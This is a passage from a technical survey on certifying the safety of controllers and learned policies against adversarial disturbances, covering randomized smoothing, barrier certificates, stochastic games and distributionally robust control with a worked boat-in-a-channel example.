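| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

For a single reading, the formula comes from comparing two Gaussian distributions whose centres are a distance B apart. This comparison doesn't apply directly over several steps, because the attacker can base later errors on earlier noise, so the readings no longer follow a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues first show that the attacker gains nothing by randomising. They then work backwards from the last step, moving the remaining budget one step earlier each time. This doesn't change the worst-case bound, because Gaussian noise is the same in all directions and only the length of the shift matters. Once the whole budget is in the first reading, the comparison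 of two Gaussians applies again.

Running the policy many times without an attacker is enough to estimate p. In their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs per task and a 95% confidence level. If all 10,000 runs stay safe, the violation probability without an attack is below about 0.0003, and the formula certifies an eta of 0.01 for budgets up to about 1.1σ. The method can therefore handle networks that take whole images as input, such as the 84 × 84 pixels of Pong, which are far too large to discretize on a grid. However, like other statistical bounds, the certificate covers a second adversary, such as the driver of the ground vehicle, only as it behaved in those runs.

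On a pole-balancing task and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the certified reward of the smoothed policy was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under an actual attack. In a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, the certificate was too weak to be useful. The formula allows for systems in which one false reading ruins everything that follows, but in Pong, play after each goal depends little on what came before. Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions about the system, since it is exact for a one-step game that depends on a single threshold.

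The boat also recovers quickly from a false reading, so the certificate is poor there too. An error of 0.2 at each of ten steps uses a budget of 0.2 × √10, or 0.63. For the controller u = -z, the best σ is around 0.4. If we ignore the limits on u, the added noise alone lowers the ten-step probability to about 0.45, and the certificate guarantees only about 0.04. Without smoothing, the probability is still about 0.73 even if an attacker uses the whole budget on one step. The recursion is much better for a designer who knows the dynamics and has only a few state variables.

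### Certified bounds in 2026

Later work extends certificates to other attackers and other measures of performance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes two of these extensions. CROP (2022) certifies individual actions as well as total rewards. ReCePS (2024) replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set of probability distributions, so that finding the worst case is a convex optimisation problem. ReCePS also covers attackers limited in the sum of their changes or the number of entries they change.

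Li and colleagues apply the ReCePS approach to an objective that also penalises variation in the total reward R:

(1/ρ) · log E[exp(ρR)], with ρ < 0.

For small ρ, the objective is close to the average of R plus ρ/2 times its variance, so a more negative ρ means more caution. If R is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a violation, the objective ranks policies by their probability of staying safe. Caution makes a difference when some bad outcomes are worse than others, for example when repairing a machine costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5.

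Cautious training generally led to higher certified bounds, especially for large attacks. On a simulated moon landing, the bounds rose as Li and colleagues lowered ρ in training from -0.3 to -0.7, then fell at -0.8. They explain the pattern using the machine example, where the best policy is to repair the machine once wear passes a threshold. A cautious policy repairs earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when the measured wear is slightly wrong, but a policy that is too cautious makes needless repairs.

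These certificates have two limitations. First, the calculation assumes that the attacker changes only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is enough for their own guarantee, while Li and colleagues assume it. Second, for attackers with a limit B on the sum of their changes, Li and colleagues use the fact that the attack can raise the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(B/2σ) - 1. At B = σ this is 0.38, so a violation probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.39. The smoothing formula covers the same attackers and gives a tighter bound of 0.09. In the moon landing, σ is 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1, but the bound already allows an increase of 0.95 at a budget of 0.2.

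*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) computes how much error a policy can tolerate, defined as the largest deviation in the observation probabilities that keeps the policy's value above a threshold. Allowing a larger deviation never raises the worst-case value, so a standard root-finding search can locate the limit. For the boat under u = -z, the largest tolerable measurement error for a ten-step probability of 0.5 is about 0.4.

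A run-time supervisor offers another kind of protection. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies one as a complement to, or substitute for, robust training of policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Whether a supervisor helps depends on which measurements the attacker can reach. The Safe-visor architecture aims to keep a quadrotor safe under any network command, so false readings that reach only the network add no new danger. But the supervisor and the safety advisor need the true state. If they use the same false reading as the network, their risk calculations apply to a state the quadrotor isn't in.

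### Tampering with commands

An attacker can also leave the measurements alone and change the controller's command on its way to the motor. This is easier to design against, because the controller still knows the true state x and can choose the best u for each state separately. The tampering is then an ordinary input w, and the max-min recursion applies to synthesis as well as verification. Niu models attacks on actuators as a stochastic game in which the adversary tries to minimise the probability that the system meets a temporal-logic requirement, such as "visit A and later B". The controller is then computed by value iteration.

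The designer has to limit the tampering, because an attacker that can replace every command leaves the controller with no influence. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two models by Tessler and colleagues with such limits. In one, the attacker's command replaces the controller's with a fixed probability. In the other, the motor executes a mixture of the two commands.

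For the boat without a current, suppose the motor executes 80% of the controller's command plus 20% of the attacker's. The attacker can push by up to 0.2, as the current did, but the controller also loses a fifth of its strength. Within 0.8 of the middle, the controller can compensate by issuing larger commands, and each step is safe with probability 0.976. At x = 1, even its largest command is too weak to compensate, and the probability falls to 0.933. Suppose instead that the attacker replaces the command with probability 0.05. When it does, it steers outwards at full strength, so one step is safe with probability 0.963 from the middle and 0.939 from x = 1.

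### Tampering with time

An attacker can do damage just by delaying a command. Suppose the boat is at -0.5 and the controller issues u = 0.5, but the noise carries the boat to 0.4. The right command is now -0.4. If the attacker holds it back and the motor repeats the last command, the boat heads for 0.9 and stays safe with probability only 0.60. The repeated command passes a check on its size because the controller did issue it, but the effect is the same as adding a push of 0.9 to the right command, far more than the 0.2 the designer allowed for.

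The basic game can include this attack if the designer adds the last command to the state and lets the adversary either deliver the new command or repeat the old one. The game then penalizes large commands that would be dangerous if the motor repeated them.

An attacker can also make a system fail by delaying it past a deadline. Niu models this with a durational stochastic game, which tracks time and lets the adversary attack both the timing and the actuators. In one case study, two water tanks must reach a level of at least 0.3, with their levels within 0.1 of each other, before time 5. The controller from the game met this requirement under attack, while a controller designed without an adversary in mind met it only when there was no attack. In a second case study, three roads in a network of four traffic junctions must each hold no more than ten vehicles at some moment within the first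 five time units. The controller from the game achieved this under attack as well.

Both additions enlarge the grid. With 20 possible commands, storing the last command turns the boat's 20 states into 400, and adding a clock that counts ten steps raises the total to 4,000. Niu therefore also develops a method that needs no finite abstraction.

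## Proving safety with a certificate instead of a grid

A certificate replaces the growing grid of cells with a single function V of the state. If V meets three conditions, each involving states at most one step ahead, it bounds the probability of a violation over the whole horizon.

Suppose the controller is fixed, say a trained network π that issues u = π(x). The conditions are:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
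2. V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state x and for every w in W, E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) + c.

If they hold, then for every adversary strategy

P(violation within H steps) ≤ V(x0) + cH.

V measures danger and is at least 1 when the system is unsafe. The third condition, called the drift condition, limits how fast V can rise on average, whatever the adversary does. If V starts low, it therefore rarely reaches 1 within a few steps. Control engineers call such a function a barrier certificate. If c = 0, the values of V up to the first violation form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

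The drift condition involves only one pass through the network, whereas a method based on reachable sets needs all H.

### Why one step is enough

Let J_n(x) be the highest probability with which the adversary can cause a violation within n steps, starting from x. We want to show that J_n(x) ≤ V(x) + cn for every n.

With no steps to go, J_0 is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so the first two conditions give J_0 ≤ V. Now suppose the claim holds for n steps. At an unsafe state, J_(n+1) is 1 and V is already at least 1. At a safe state,

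J_(n+1)(x) = max over w of E[J_n(next state)] ≤ max over w of E[V(next state)] + cn ≤ V(x) + c(n + 1).

The last inequality is the drift condition, and it is the only step that uses the adversary's worst case. If the condition held only for w = 0, or for w averaged over some distribution, the inequality could fail for the input the adversary chooses. As in the max-min recursion, memory does not help the adversary.

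*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) gives this backward induction for systems with noise and no adversary. The older proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever exceeds a given level. The newer proof compares the certificate with the exact recursion, which shows where a bound loses accuracy.

Designing a controller along with V requires, for every safe x, a single u that satisfies the drift condition for every w. The controller therefore chooses u before the adversary chooses w, as in the controller-first game.

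### A worked example

Let the closed loop, with the controller already included, be

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) + noise,

with w between -0.1 and 0.1 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.01. The state is unsafe once its size reaches 1. We try V(x) = x², which is non-negative and at least 1 at every unsafe state.

The expected square of the next state is the square of its mean plus the variance, so E[V(next state)] = (0.5x + w)² + 0.01. The worst w pushes outwards, in the direction of x. V then rises on average by

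(0.5|x| + 0.1)² + 0.01 - x² = 7/300 - 0.75(|x| - 1/15)².

The subtracted square is never negative, so the rise is at most 7/300, and c is about 0.023. For ten steps from x = 0, the risk is at most 0 + 10 × 0.023, or about 0.23. Without the adversary, the rise is 0.01 - 0.75x², which gives c = 0.01 and a bound of 0.10.

The true risk is far smaller. The effect of each push halves with every later step, so all the adversary's pushes together move the state by at most 0.2 (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …). The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.115. A violation therefore requires noise of almost seven standard deviations, and the probability of that within ten steps is below one in a billion.

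The certificate is valid but misjudges the danger. At x = 0.5 it counts a risk of 0.25, although the system almost always recovers from there. Other functions do much better on the same system:

| V(x) | Ten-step bound with the adversary | Ten-step bound with noise only |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| x⁴ | 0.027 | 0.0036 |
| 0 if safe, 1 if unsafe | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| exp(25(x² - 1)) | 2 in 100 million | 7 in 100 billion |

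The third function is the crudest possible, and its c is simply the risk of a single step from the worst safe state. It suits the boat in its channel particularly well, because all safe positions of the boat are equally good under the best policy. There c is 0.024, and the ten-step bound is 0.24, compared with an exact risk of 0.216. A slightly different drift condition closes even this gap. If

E[V(next state)] ≤ (1 - c)V(x) + c,

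the risk is at most 1 - (1 - c)^H · (1 - V(x0)), which for the boat is exactly 0.216. This is a special case of the conditions that Chen and colleagues analyse. For V = x² in the worked example, the same change only lowers the bound from 0.23 to 0.21, so the choice of V matters much more than the form of the condition.

### From noise to an adversary

The right-hand column of the table does not apply to a system with an adversary. Suppose the adversary in the worked example can push by up to 0.5. The noise-only certificate still gives 0.10, because its calculation does not include w. But a constant push of 0.5 moves the average state towards 1, which makes a violation within ten steps more likely than not. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) contains a similar case, in which a certificate for a polynomial system becomes invalid when the system gains an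 input.

A designer who finds a certificate in the literature on noise must therefore recheck the drift condition for every w. If V is convex and w enters the dynamics linearly, checking the corners of W is enough, because the expected value of V is largest at one of them. When each adversary input lies between two limits, W has two corners for one input and 1,024 for ten. A neural network used as V is generally not convex, so the check has to cover all of W.

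Work that combines noise and an adversary is rare. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, give the example of a water tank filled by random rain and drained by a demand that is known only to lie within a range. Their adversary chooses after chance has drawn the noise, so their condition takes the average of the worst cases:

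E[max over w of V(next state)] ≤ V(x).

The game in this framework uses the worst case of the averages, which can't be larger than the average of the worst cases. A certificate that holds against an adversary that sees the noise is therefore valid for the game too, though its bound may be looser than necessary. For V = x² in the worked example, letting the adversary see the noise raises c to 0.036 and the ten-step bound to 0.36.

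The average of worst cases is hard to compute. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan show that if V is concave and the dynamics satisfy a convexity condition, the designer can replace the noise with its mean and still get a valid bound. But a non-negative function that is concave on the whole real line is constant, so this is useful only if the state stays within a limited range, such as water levels above zero.

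Their numerical examples are small, and the bounds are loose. In one, the adversary moves a number up or down by at most v in each step, where v is random and uniform between 0 and 0.2. The number must stay at or below 20 for four steps, with an eta of 0.25. Adding up separate bounds for each step proves this for starting values up to 1, and the concave method proves it for values up to 4.6. But four steps can add at most 0.8, so every starting value up to 19.2 is certain to stay safe.

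The other example has two state variables, and in each step the adversary can choose any mixture of two matrices to govern the motion. The second variable must stay below 3, and the certificate is that variable divided by 3. From starting values of at most 1, the certificate guarantees safety over unlimited time with probability at least 2/3. The true risk is zero, because the second variable never rises above its starting value. Neither example contains a neural network.

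*Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) also combines an adversarial disturbance, chosen by an environment player, with random disturbances. Its certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target. The proof again compares the certificate with the backward recursion at each step.

*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats noise and worst-case disturbances separately. For linear systems, one convex program finds a quadratic certificate and a linear controller that keep the system safe forever against any bounded disturbance. A second program handles unbounded noise and guarantees a probability of safety over a finite horizon. Neither program covers a quadrotor with Gaussian noise above a vehicle with bounded acceleration,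 because that system combines noise with a worst-case disturbance.

### Training a network as the certificate

In one dimension, we can try functions for V by hand. For a nonlinear system with a neural controller, we can train a second network to serve as V. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) does this in a loop between a learner and a verifier.

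1. The program places a grid of points over the state set and draws several random next states from each point.
2. The learner trains V to reduce a loss, which grows wherever the average of V over those next states is not far enough below V at the point itself.
3. The verifier checks the condition rigorously at every grid point.
4. If some points fail, the program draws more next states there and returns to the second step. It stops when all points pass or time runs out.

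The samples in the second step only guide the training. A sample average doesn't prove a bound on the true average, so the verifier divides the noise into small cells, computes an upper bound on V for each cell, and combines these bounds into an upper bound on E[V(next state)].

This covers the grid points but not the states between them. For those, the verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output changes when its input changes. Let every state lie within a distance τ of a grid point, and let L_f, L_π and L_V be the constants of the dynamics, the controller and V. If we move from a grid point to a nearby state, then

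- the command changes by at most L_π τ;
- the next state changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, for any given noise;
- V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1) τ;
- V at the present state changes by at most L_V τ.

The two changes in V add up to at most τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1). If V falls on average by more than τK at each grid point, it also falls on average at every state in between. The loss penalises a large L_V because a steep V would require a finer grid.

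Lechner and colleagues consider only noise, and prove that the system reaches a small region around its target with probability 1. They require V to fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system enters this region, which it then never leaves. The expected time to reach the region is at most V(x0) divided by that amount. This property differs from the one in this framework because it does not bound the probability that the system enters an unsafe state on the way.

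To get a finite-horizon safety bound against an adversary, we have to change the check. We add the condition that V ≥ 1 at unsafe states and place a second grid over W, so that every w lies within τ_w of a grid point. An argument like the one above then requires, at every pair of grid points,

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) + c - τK - τ_w L_V L_f,

where L_f now also covers changes in w. The learner must train on next states under the worst w it has found, and the number of checks is multiplied by the number of points in W. Lechner and colleagues do not carry out this extension.

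In the worked example, we cap V = x² at 1, which preserves all three conditions and limits the slope of V to 2. The closed loop halves any difference in the state, so K = 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3. With 1,000 grid points between -1 and 1, τ is 0.001 and the margin is 0.003. This raises the certified c from 0.023 to about 0.026 and the ten-step bound from 0.23 to 0.26.

This margin enters the bound once per step, so longer horizons require a smaller margin and a finer grid. For the quadrotor's 600 steps, c must stay below 1.7 in 100,000. With K = 3, a uniform grid needs 180,000 points per dimension just to make the margin that small, or more than 30 billion points in two dimensions.

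Lechner and colleagues ran two experiments, each with two state variables. One uses a linear system with limited control inputs, and the other uses a pendulum that the controller balances upright. In both, the controller has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and V has one. The loop found a valid V for the linear system in four rounds, with τ = 0.002, and for the pendulum in two rounds, with τ = 0.01. The linear system took about three times as long as the pendulum. The linear system's grid needs at least 52,500 points, and a grid over the corresponding region in four dimensions would need at least 3.8 billion at the same τ.

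### Beyond two dimensions

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) avoids the separate verifier. Its method divides the state set into cells, bounds V and its expected change over each cell, and uses the violations those bounds allow as the training loss for V. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere. The program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells where it can, so it does less computation where the conditions are easy to meet. The same training can adjust a neural controller along with V, using violations of the certificate's conditions to guide changes to the controller.

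This method worked for systems with up to five state variables. For systems with at least ten, Kong and colleagues train V on sampled states and get a weaker guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state set. Their systems run in continuous time and have noise but no adversary. The exception would be more worrying with an adversary, who could steer the system into the small region where the conditions may fail.

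In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) give V a constant value in each cell of a partition. The expected value of V is then a sum of cell values weighted by transition probabilities, and a linear program finds V and a controller together. The program contains a maximum over transition probabilities, but this covers only the uncertainty about where in its cell the state lies, not an adversary's choices. The only disturbance is Gaussian noise. A designer could include an adversary by widening the range of transition probabilities until it covers every w.

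If V is a polynomial, the proof can avoid cells. In the worked example, completing the square proved the drift condition for all x at once. Sum-of-squares optimisation automates this for many variables. It searches for a way to write V(x) + c - E[V(next state)] as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. This search is a convex problem, but it requires polynomial dynamics. A ReLU controller is not a polynomial, so the designer has to approximate it and account for the error.

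*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) also allows the polynomial to differ from step to step. The conditions allow for a gap at each step between the certificate and the exact recursion, and the final guarantee subtracts these gaps. This work, too, covers noise but no adversary.

Relaxing the drift condition can also make the search easier. *k-inductive* certificates let V rise by a limited amount in single steps, provided it doesn't rise overall across any k consecutive steps. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains the idea for systems without noise, then extends it to random ones. In a game, the k-step condition would have to hold for every way the adversary could react during those k steps, which is harder than checking one input at a time.

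Reinforcement learning may also supply a candidate for V, because it estimates the long-term value of each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that if a policy meets its requirement with probability 1, its value function under suitable rewards can be turned into a certificate. They tested this on finite grid worlds without an adversary. Training gives only an approximate value function, so the designer still has to check the certificate conditions.

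### Certificates compared with the recursion

A certificate gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which an exact recursion would compute directly. In the worked example, this bound ranged from 0.23 to 2 in 100 million, depending on V. If the certificate can change with the number of remaining steps, the bound can equal the worst-case risk. The exact risks J_n are themselves a certificate of this kind, with no loss at any step. But finding them requires solving the recursion, so certificates are useful in practice when a simpler function gives a bound that is close enough.

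Certificates are also attractive for larger systems because a polynomial or a small network takes up little memory, unlike the quadrotor's transition tables. But the conditions must hold at every state, and proving this can be as hard as filling the table. Fochesato and colleagues note that even checking whether a given function is a valid barrier is NP-hard. Kong and colleagues reached five dimensions with full guarantees, only slightly more than the four or so that Ding and colleagues gave as the practical limit for grids. Methods that use sampling or polynomials can handle more dimensions, but they give a weaker guarantee or restrict the dynamics.

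*Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) explains that it can be enough for the conditions to hold on a suitable bounded region, because the proof may treat the state as frozen once it leaves the safe set. The region must still include every state the system can reach in one step from a safe state. With Gaussian noise this means the whole space, unless the designer sets V to 1 everywhere outside the safe set, as in the third row of the table.

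Some certificates are complete, meaning that one exists whenever the system meets the requirement. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, describe such a certificate condition for reaching a target without a time limit. It applies to systems with noise only, and assumes that the system cannot stay forever in the part of the safe set outside the target. They also point out that safety certificates without a time limit prove nothing if the safe set is bounded and the noise is Gaussian, because such a system, like the boat, eventually leaves the set. The term cH in the finite-horizon bound accounts for this slow build-up of risk.

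Certificates also exist for more complex requirements, such as "visit this region again and again". *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) combines the system's state with an automaton and certifies that the system meets such a requirement with at least a given probability. Its experiments use random walks, with noise as the only disturbance.

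Even when a certificate is guaranteed to exist, a program may not find it. A polynomial of the chosen degree or a network of the chosen size may be unable to represent it, in which case Lechner and colleagues' loop runs until its time limit and returns "Unknown". The designer then can't tell whether the controller is dangerous, the function is too simple or the grid is too coarse. The recursion on a finite abstraction always returns a number. That number may be too pessimistic to use, but it comes with a worst-case adversary strategy for the abstract game.

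## An adversary that chooses the noise distribution

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a noise distribution that the designer must supply. For the boat, the guarantee failed when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.4. One remedy is to let the adversary choose the distribution too.

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, built a game in which the adversary picks a probability distribution for the disturbance at each step, and the disturbance is then sampled from it. The adversary may pick only from an ambiguity set, a set of distributions that the controller knows in advance. Yang calls this adversary fictitious because it stands for what the designer doesn't know about the noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety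 and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, extended the game to reach-avoid tasks and to ambiguity sets built around data.

### The set, the order of moves and the recursion

The system is x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where w is now random and lies in a compact set W. The ambiguity set D contains distributions on W.

1. The controller sees x and chooses u.
2. The adversary sees x and u and chooses a distribution μ from D.
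3. Chance draws w from μ, which determines the next state.

The adversary can load the dice but can't decide how they fall. For a safe x, the recursion is

V_(n+1)(x) = max over u of [ inf over μ in D of E_μ[V_n(f(x, u, w))] ],

where E_μ is the average when w has distribution μ. Chen and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy attains the maximum. The adversary may only be able to come arbitrarily close to its best result, whereas in the game of Ding and colleagues it always has a worst-case strategy.

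For systems with finitely many states, the same idea is called a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates two versions of it to stochastic games. If the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, the problem matches a perfect-information game, like the controller-first game here. If it must choose them together for all actions in a state, the problem matches a game with simultaneous moves.

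### How far a distribution may stray

Chen and colleagues define D with the Wasserstein distance. Picture a distribution as a heap of sand. The distance between two heaps is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where moving an amount of sand costs that amount times the distance it travels. In symbols,

W_p(μ, ν) = [ min over transport plans of E[d(w, w′)^p] ]^(1/p),

where a transport plan is a joint distribution of w and w′ in which w follows μ and w′ follows ν. The sand picture corresponds to p = 1. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a radius θ of a nominal distribution ν:

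D = { μ : W_p(μ, ν) ≤ θ }.

If θ = 0, the designer trusts ν completely, and the problem has noise but no adversary. If θ is at least the diameter of W, the set contains every distribution on W, including the point masses, which put all the probability on a single w. The adversary gains nothing by randomising, so it can use only point masses, and the game becomes the basic one, in which the adversary picks w itself. To include ordinary noise as well, the designer can treat the pair (w, ς) as the disturbance and let D contain one distribution for each w, in which w is fixed and ς follows its known distribution.

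Between these extremes, the adversary has less freedom than in the basic game, but the guarantee does not necessarily improve. Suppose the boat's current lies in [-0.2, 0.2] and the designer knows that it averages zero. The adversary can still choose 0.2 or -0.2 with equal probability, which, as before, does as much damage as full control of the current.

### The boat when only the mean and variance are known

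Yang's main case is a designer who knows only the range, mean and variance of the noise. For the boat without a current, suppose that the noise has mean 0 and variance 0.16, as before, but may have any shape. Under u = -x the next position equals the noise, so the boat leaves the channel when the noise exceeds 1 in size. By Chebyshev's inequality,

P(|noise| ≥ 1) ≤ 0.16 / 1² = 0.16.

The adversary can bring the probability of leaving the safe set in one step as close to 0.16 as it likes, but can't reach it. It puts slightly more than 0.84 of the probability on zero noise and splits the rest between two points just beyond the banks. Noise of exactly 1 would leave the boat on the edge of the safe set, so the points must be slightly further out, which uses more variance and leaves them with slightly less than 0.16. Steering off centre makes the worst case worse, and every safe position is equally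 good, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.17.

| What the designer knows about the noise | One step safe | Ten steps safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| Within Wasserstein distance 0.005 of that Gaussian (p = 1) | 0.949 | 0.59 |
| Within 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.48 |
| Within 0.05 | 0.824 | 0.14 |
| Mean 0 and variance 0.16 only | 0.84 | 0.17 |

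The values in the Wasserstein rows, calculated for u = -x, fall quickly because the adversary uses its whole budget near the banks. With a radius of 0.01, it moves the 6% of probability closest to the banks just past them.

Few machines produce noise with three isolated spikes, so a designer can strengthen the guarantee considerably by ruling such shapes out. If the distribution has a single peak at zero, Gauss's inequality lowers the one-step risk from 0.16 to 0.071, and the ten-step guarantee rises to 0.48.

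Fochesato and colleagues use the same kind of information to find certificates. They allow all noise distributions with mean zero whose covariance matrix is close to an estimate, and they require the drift condition to hold for each one. The problem remains convex because the expected value of a quadratic certificate depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise. In the worked example on certificates, the bound of 0.23 from V = x² therefore holds for noise of any shape with the same mean and variance. The far better bound from the exponential function relied on the noise being Gaussian.

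### Turning the choice of a distribution into a finite problem

The inner minimum ranges over infinitely many distributions, and the recursion has to solve it at every state and step. Chen and colleagues simplify it by assuming that ν puts probabilities p_1, …, p_M on finitely many values ŵ_1, …, ŵ_M. A duality theorem then gives

inf over μ in D of E_μ[V(f(x, u, w))] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { -λθ^p + Σ p_i · min over w of [ V(f(x, u, w)) + λ d(w, ŵ_i)^p ] }.

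The adversary may move each ŵ_i to any w, but incurs a penalty of λ times the pth power of the distance. The total penalty for an adversary inside the ball is at most λθ^p. The formula subtracts this amount, so every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound. By the theorem, the largest of these bounds equals the exact minimum.

Suppose the boat's designer has seen five noise values, -0.6, -0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and gives each probability 1/5. All five keep the boat in the channel under u = -x, so a designer who trusts the sample would promise safety with certainty. Now let p = 1 and θ = 0.05. The smallest change that causes a failure moves one of the outer values by 0.4. With a penalty of 2.5 per unit of distance, the adversary's penalty for this move is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. This equals its gain from a failure, so each of the five minima is 1. The guaranteed probability of safety for one step is therefore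 1 - 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.875.

In the full problem, the unknowns are u, λ and one number for each ŵ_i, and there is one constraint for each w in W. Chen and colleagues use an adaptive grid over W to make the number of constraints finite. If the grid missed the worst w, the guarantee would be too high. The number of constraints typically grows exponentially with the dimension of W, in addition to the usual growth with the dimension of the state.

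### Heating a room after a few measurements

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a heater that is either on or off must bring a room from about 23.7 °C to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within 12 steps, with an eta of 0.1. The disturbance is uniform on [-0.12, 0.12], but the designer sees only N samples of it. They computed one controller with the ambiguity set and one that treats the samples as the true distribution, and repeated this 100 times for each N. They calculated each controller's success probability under the true distribution, from the worst starting temperature.

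| N | θ | Average success, robust | Met the target, robust | Average success, samples only | Met the target, samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 99 | 66.2% | 54 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95.8% | 100 | 85.5% | 66 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 95.7% | 99 | 88.8% | 68 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 95.8% | 100 | 89.5% | 74 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 95.8% | 100 | 93.0% | 86 |

To save energy, both controllers left the heater off whenever the computed success probability stayed at 0.9 or more, which is why the second one fails so often. Chen and colleagues list ten runs with N = 5. Three of the samples had a mean above 0.035, although the true mean is zero. The controllers computed from those three relied on temperature predictions that were too high, and succeeded with probabilities of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.35.

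The energy-saving rule does not guarantee a success probability of 0.9 in general, for much the same reason that the Safe-visor supervisor can exceed its eta. Suppose an input leads with equal probability to a state where the best success probability is 1 or to one where it is 0.8. The average is 0.9, so the rule allows the input. In the first state, the rule also allows an input that succeeds with probability 0.9, and the overall success probability drops to 0.85.

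The ambiguity sets in this experiment also miss the true distribution fairly often. A short calculation shows that, with a single sample and θ = 0.1, the set contains the uniform distribution only if the sample is within 0.098 of zero, which happens 82% of the time. With 40 samples, the empirical distribution is on average about 0.012 from the true one, more than twice the radius of the set. The robust controllers still did well, which is evidence that a little caution helps, but Chen and colleagues point out that their theory does not guarantee these high success rates.

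For larger systems, Chen and colleagues use sum-of-squares optimisation to find a certificate whose drift condition holds for every distribution in D. With an eta of 0.08, a system with four state variables stayed within its safe set for 100 steps in 98.13% of 10,000 simulated runs. In a one-dimensional system with an eta of 0.1 over 40 steps, 99.3% of runs were safe with θ = 0.1 and 91.8% with θ = 0.01. Both certificates came from five samples of a broad, truncated Gaussian distribution. No five values can represent such a distribution to within 0.1, so the true noise distribution was outside D for both values of θ and the theorem did not apply.

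### Choosing the radius from data

A designer who wants the guarantee to apply has to choose θ more carefully. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) and similar work start from N independent samples and build an empirical distribution that gives each sample probability 1/N. Results on how fast the empirical distribution converges to the true one then provide a radius for which the ball around it contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) explains that this confidence depends on both the radius and the sample size.

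A radius large enough to include the true distribution can push the guarantee far below the true probability. The boat's true Gaussian noise lies at a distance of about 0.11 from the five values in the example above. With θ = 0.11, the guarantee drops to 0.725 for one step and 0.04 for ten, although the true ten-step probability is 0.88. The typical distance shrinks slowly with more data. Halving it takes four times as many samples for noise with one component and sixteen times as many for noise with four.

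*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) separates uncertainty about the environment from uncertainty about the system. It uses samples to determine the radius for the environment. An adaptive controller, which estimates and cancels disturbances during operation, certifies the radius for the system without samples of the system's distribution.

All of this assumes that the samples come from the distribution the machine will later face, but an adversary can behave well while the designer collects data. For this case, Chen and colleagues let the designer set the centre and radius from prior knowledge, without any statistical confidence guarantee for that choice.

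### Confidence in the data and probability of safety

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, skip the ambiguity set and derive a certificate directly from the samples. They look for a function h that is positive on a region of safe states and at most zero at unsafe ones. For each of M sampled disturbances and every safe x, they require

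h(next state) ≥ 0.99 h(x).

None of the sampled disturbances can then push the system out of the region. A new disturbance might, but only with a small probability r if M is large enough. When h is a weighted sum of m fixed terms, it suffices that

M ≥ (2/r) · (ln(1/α) + m).

Here α is the probability of drawing a misleading sample. With confidence 1 - α, the system stays in the region for H steps with probability at least (1 - r)^H, from every starting state in the region.

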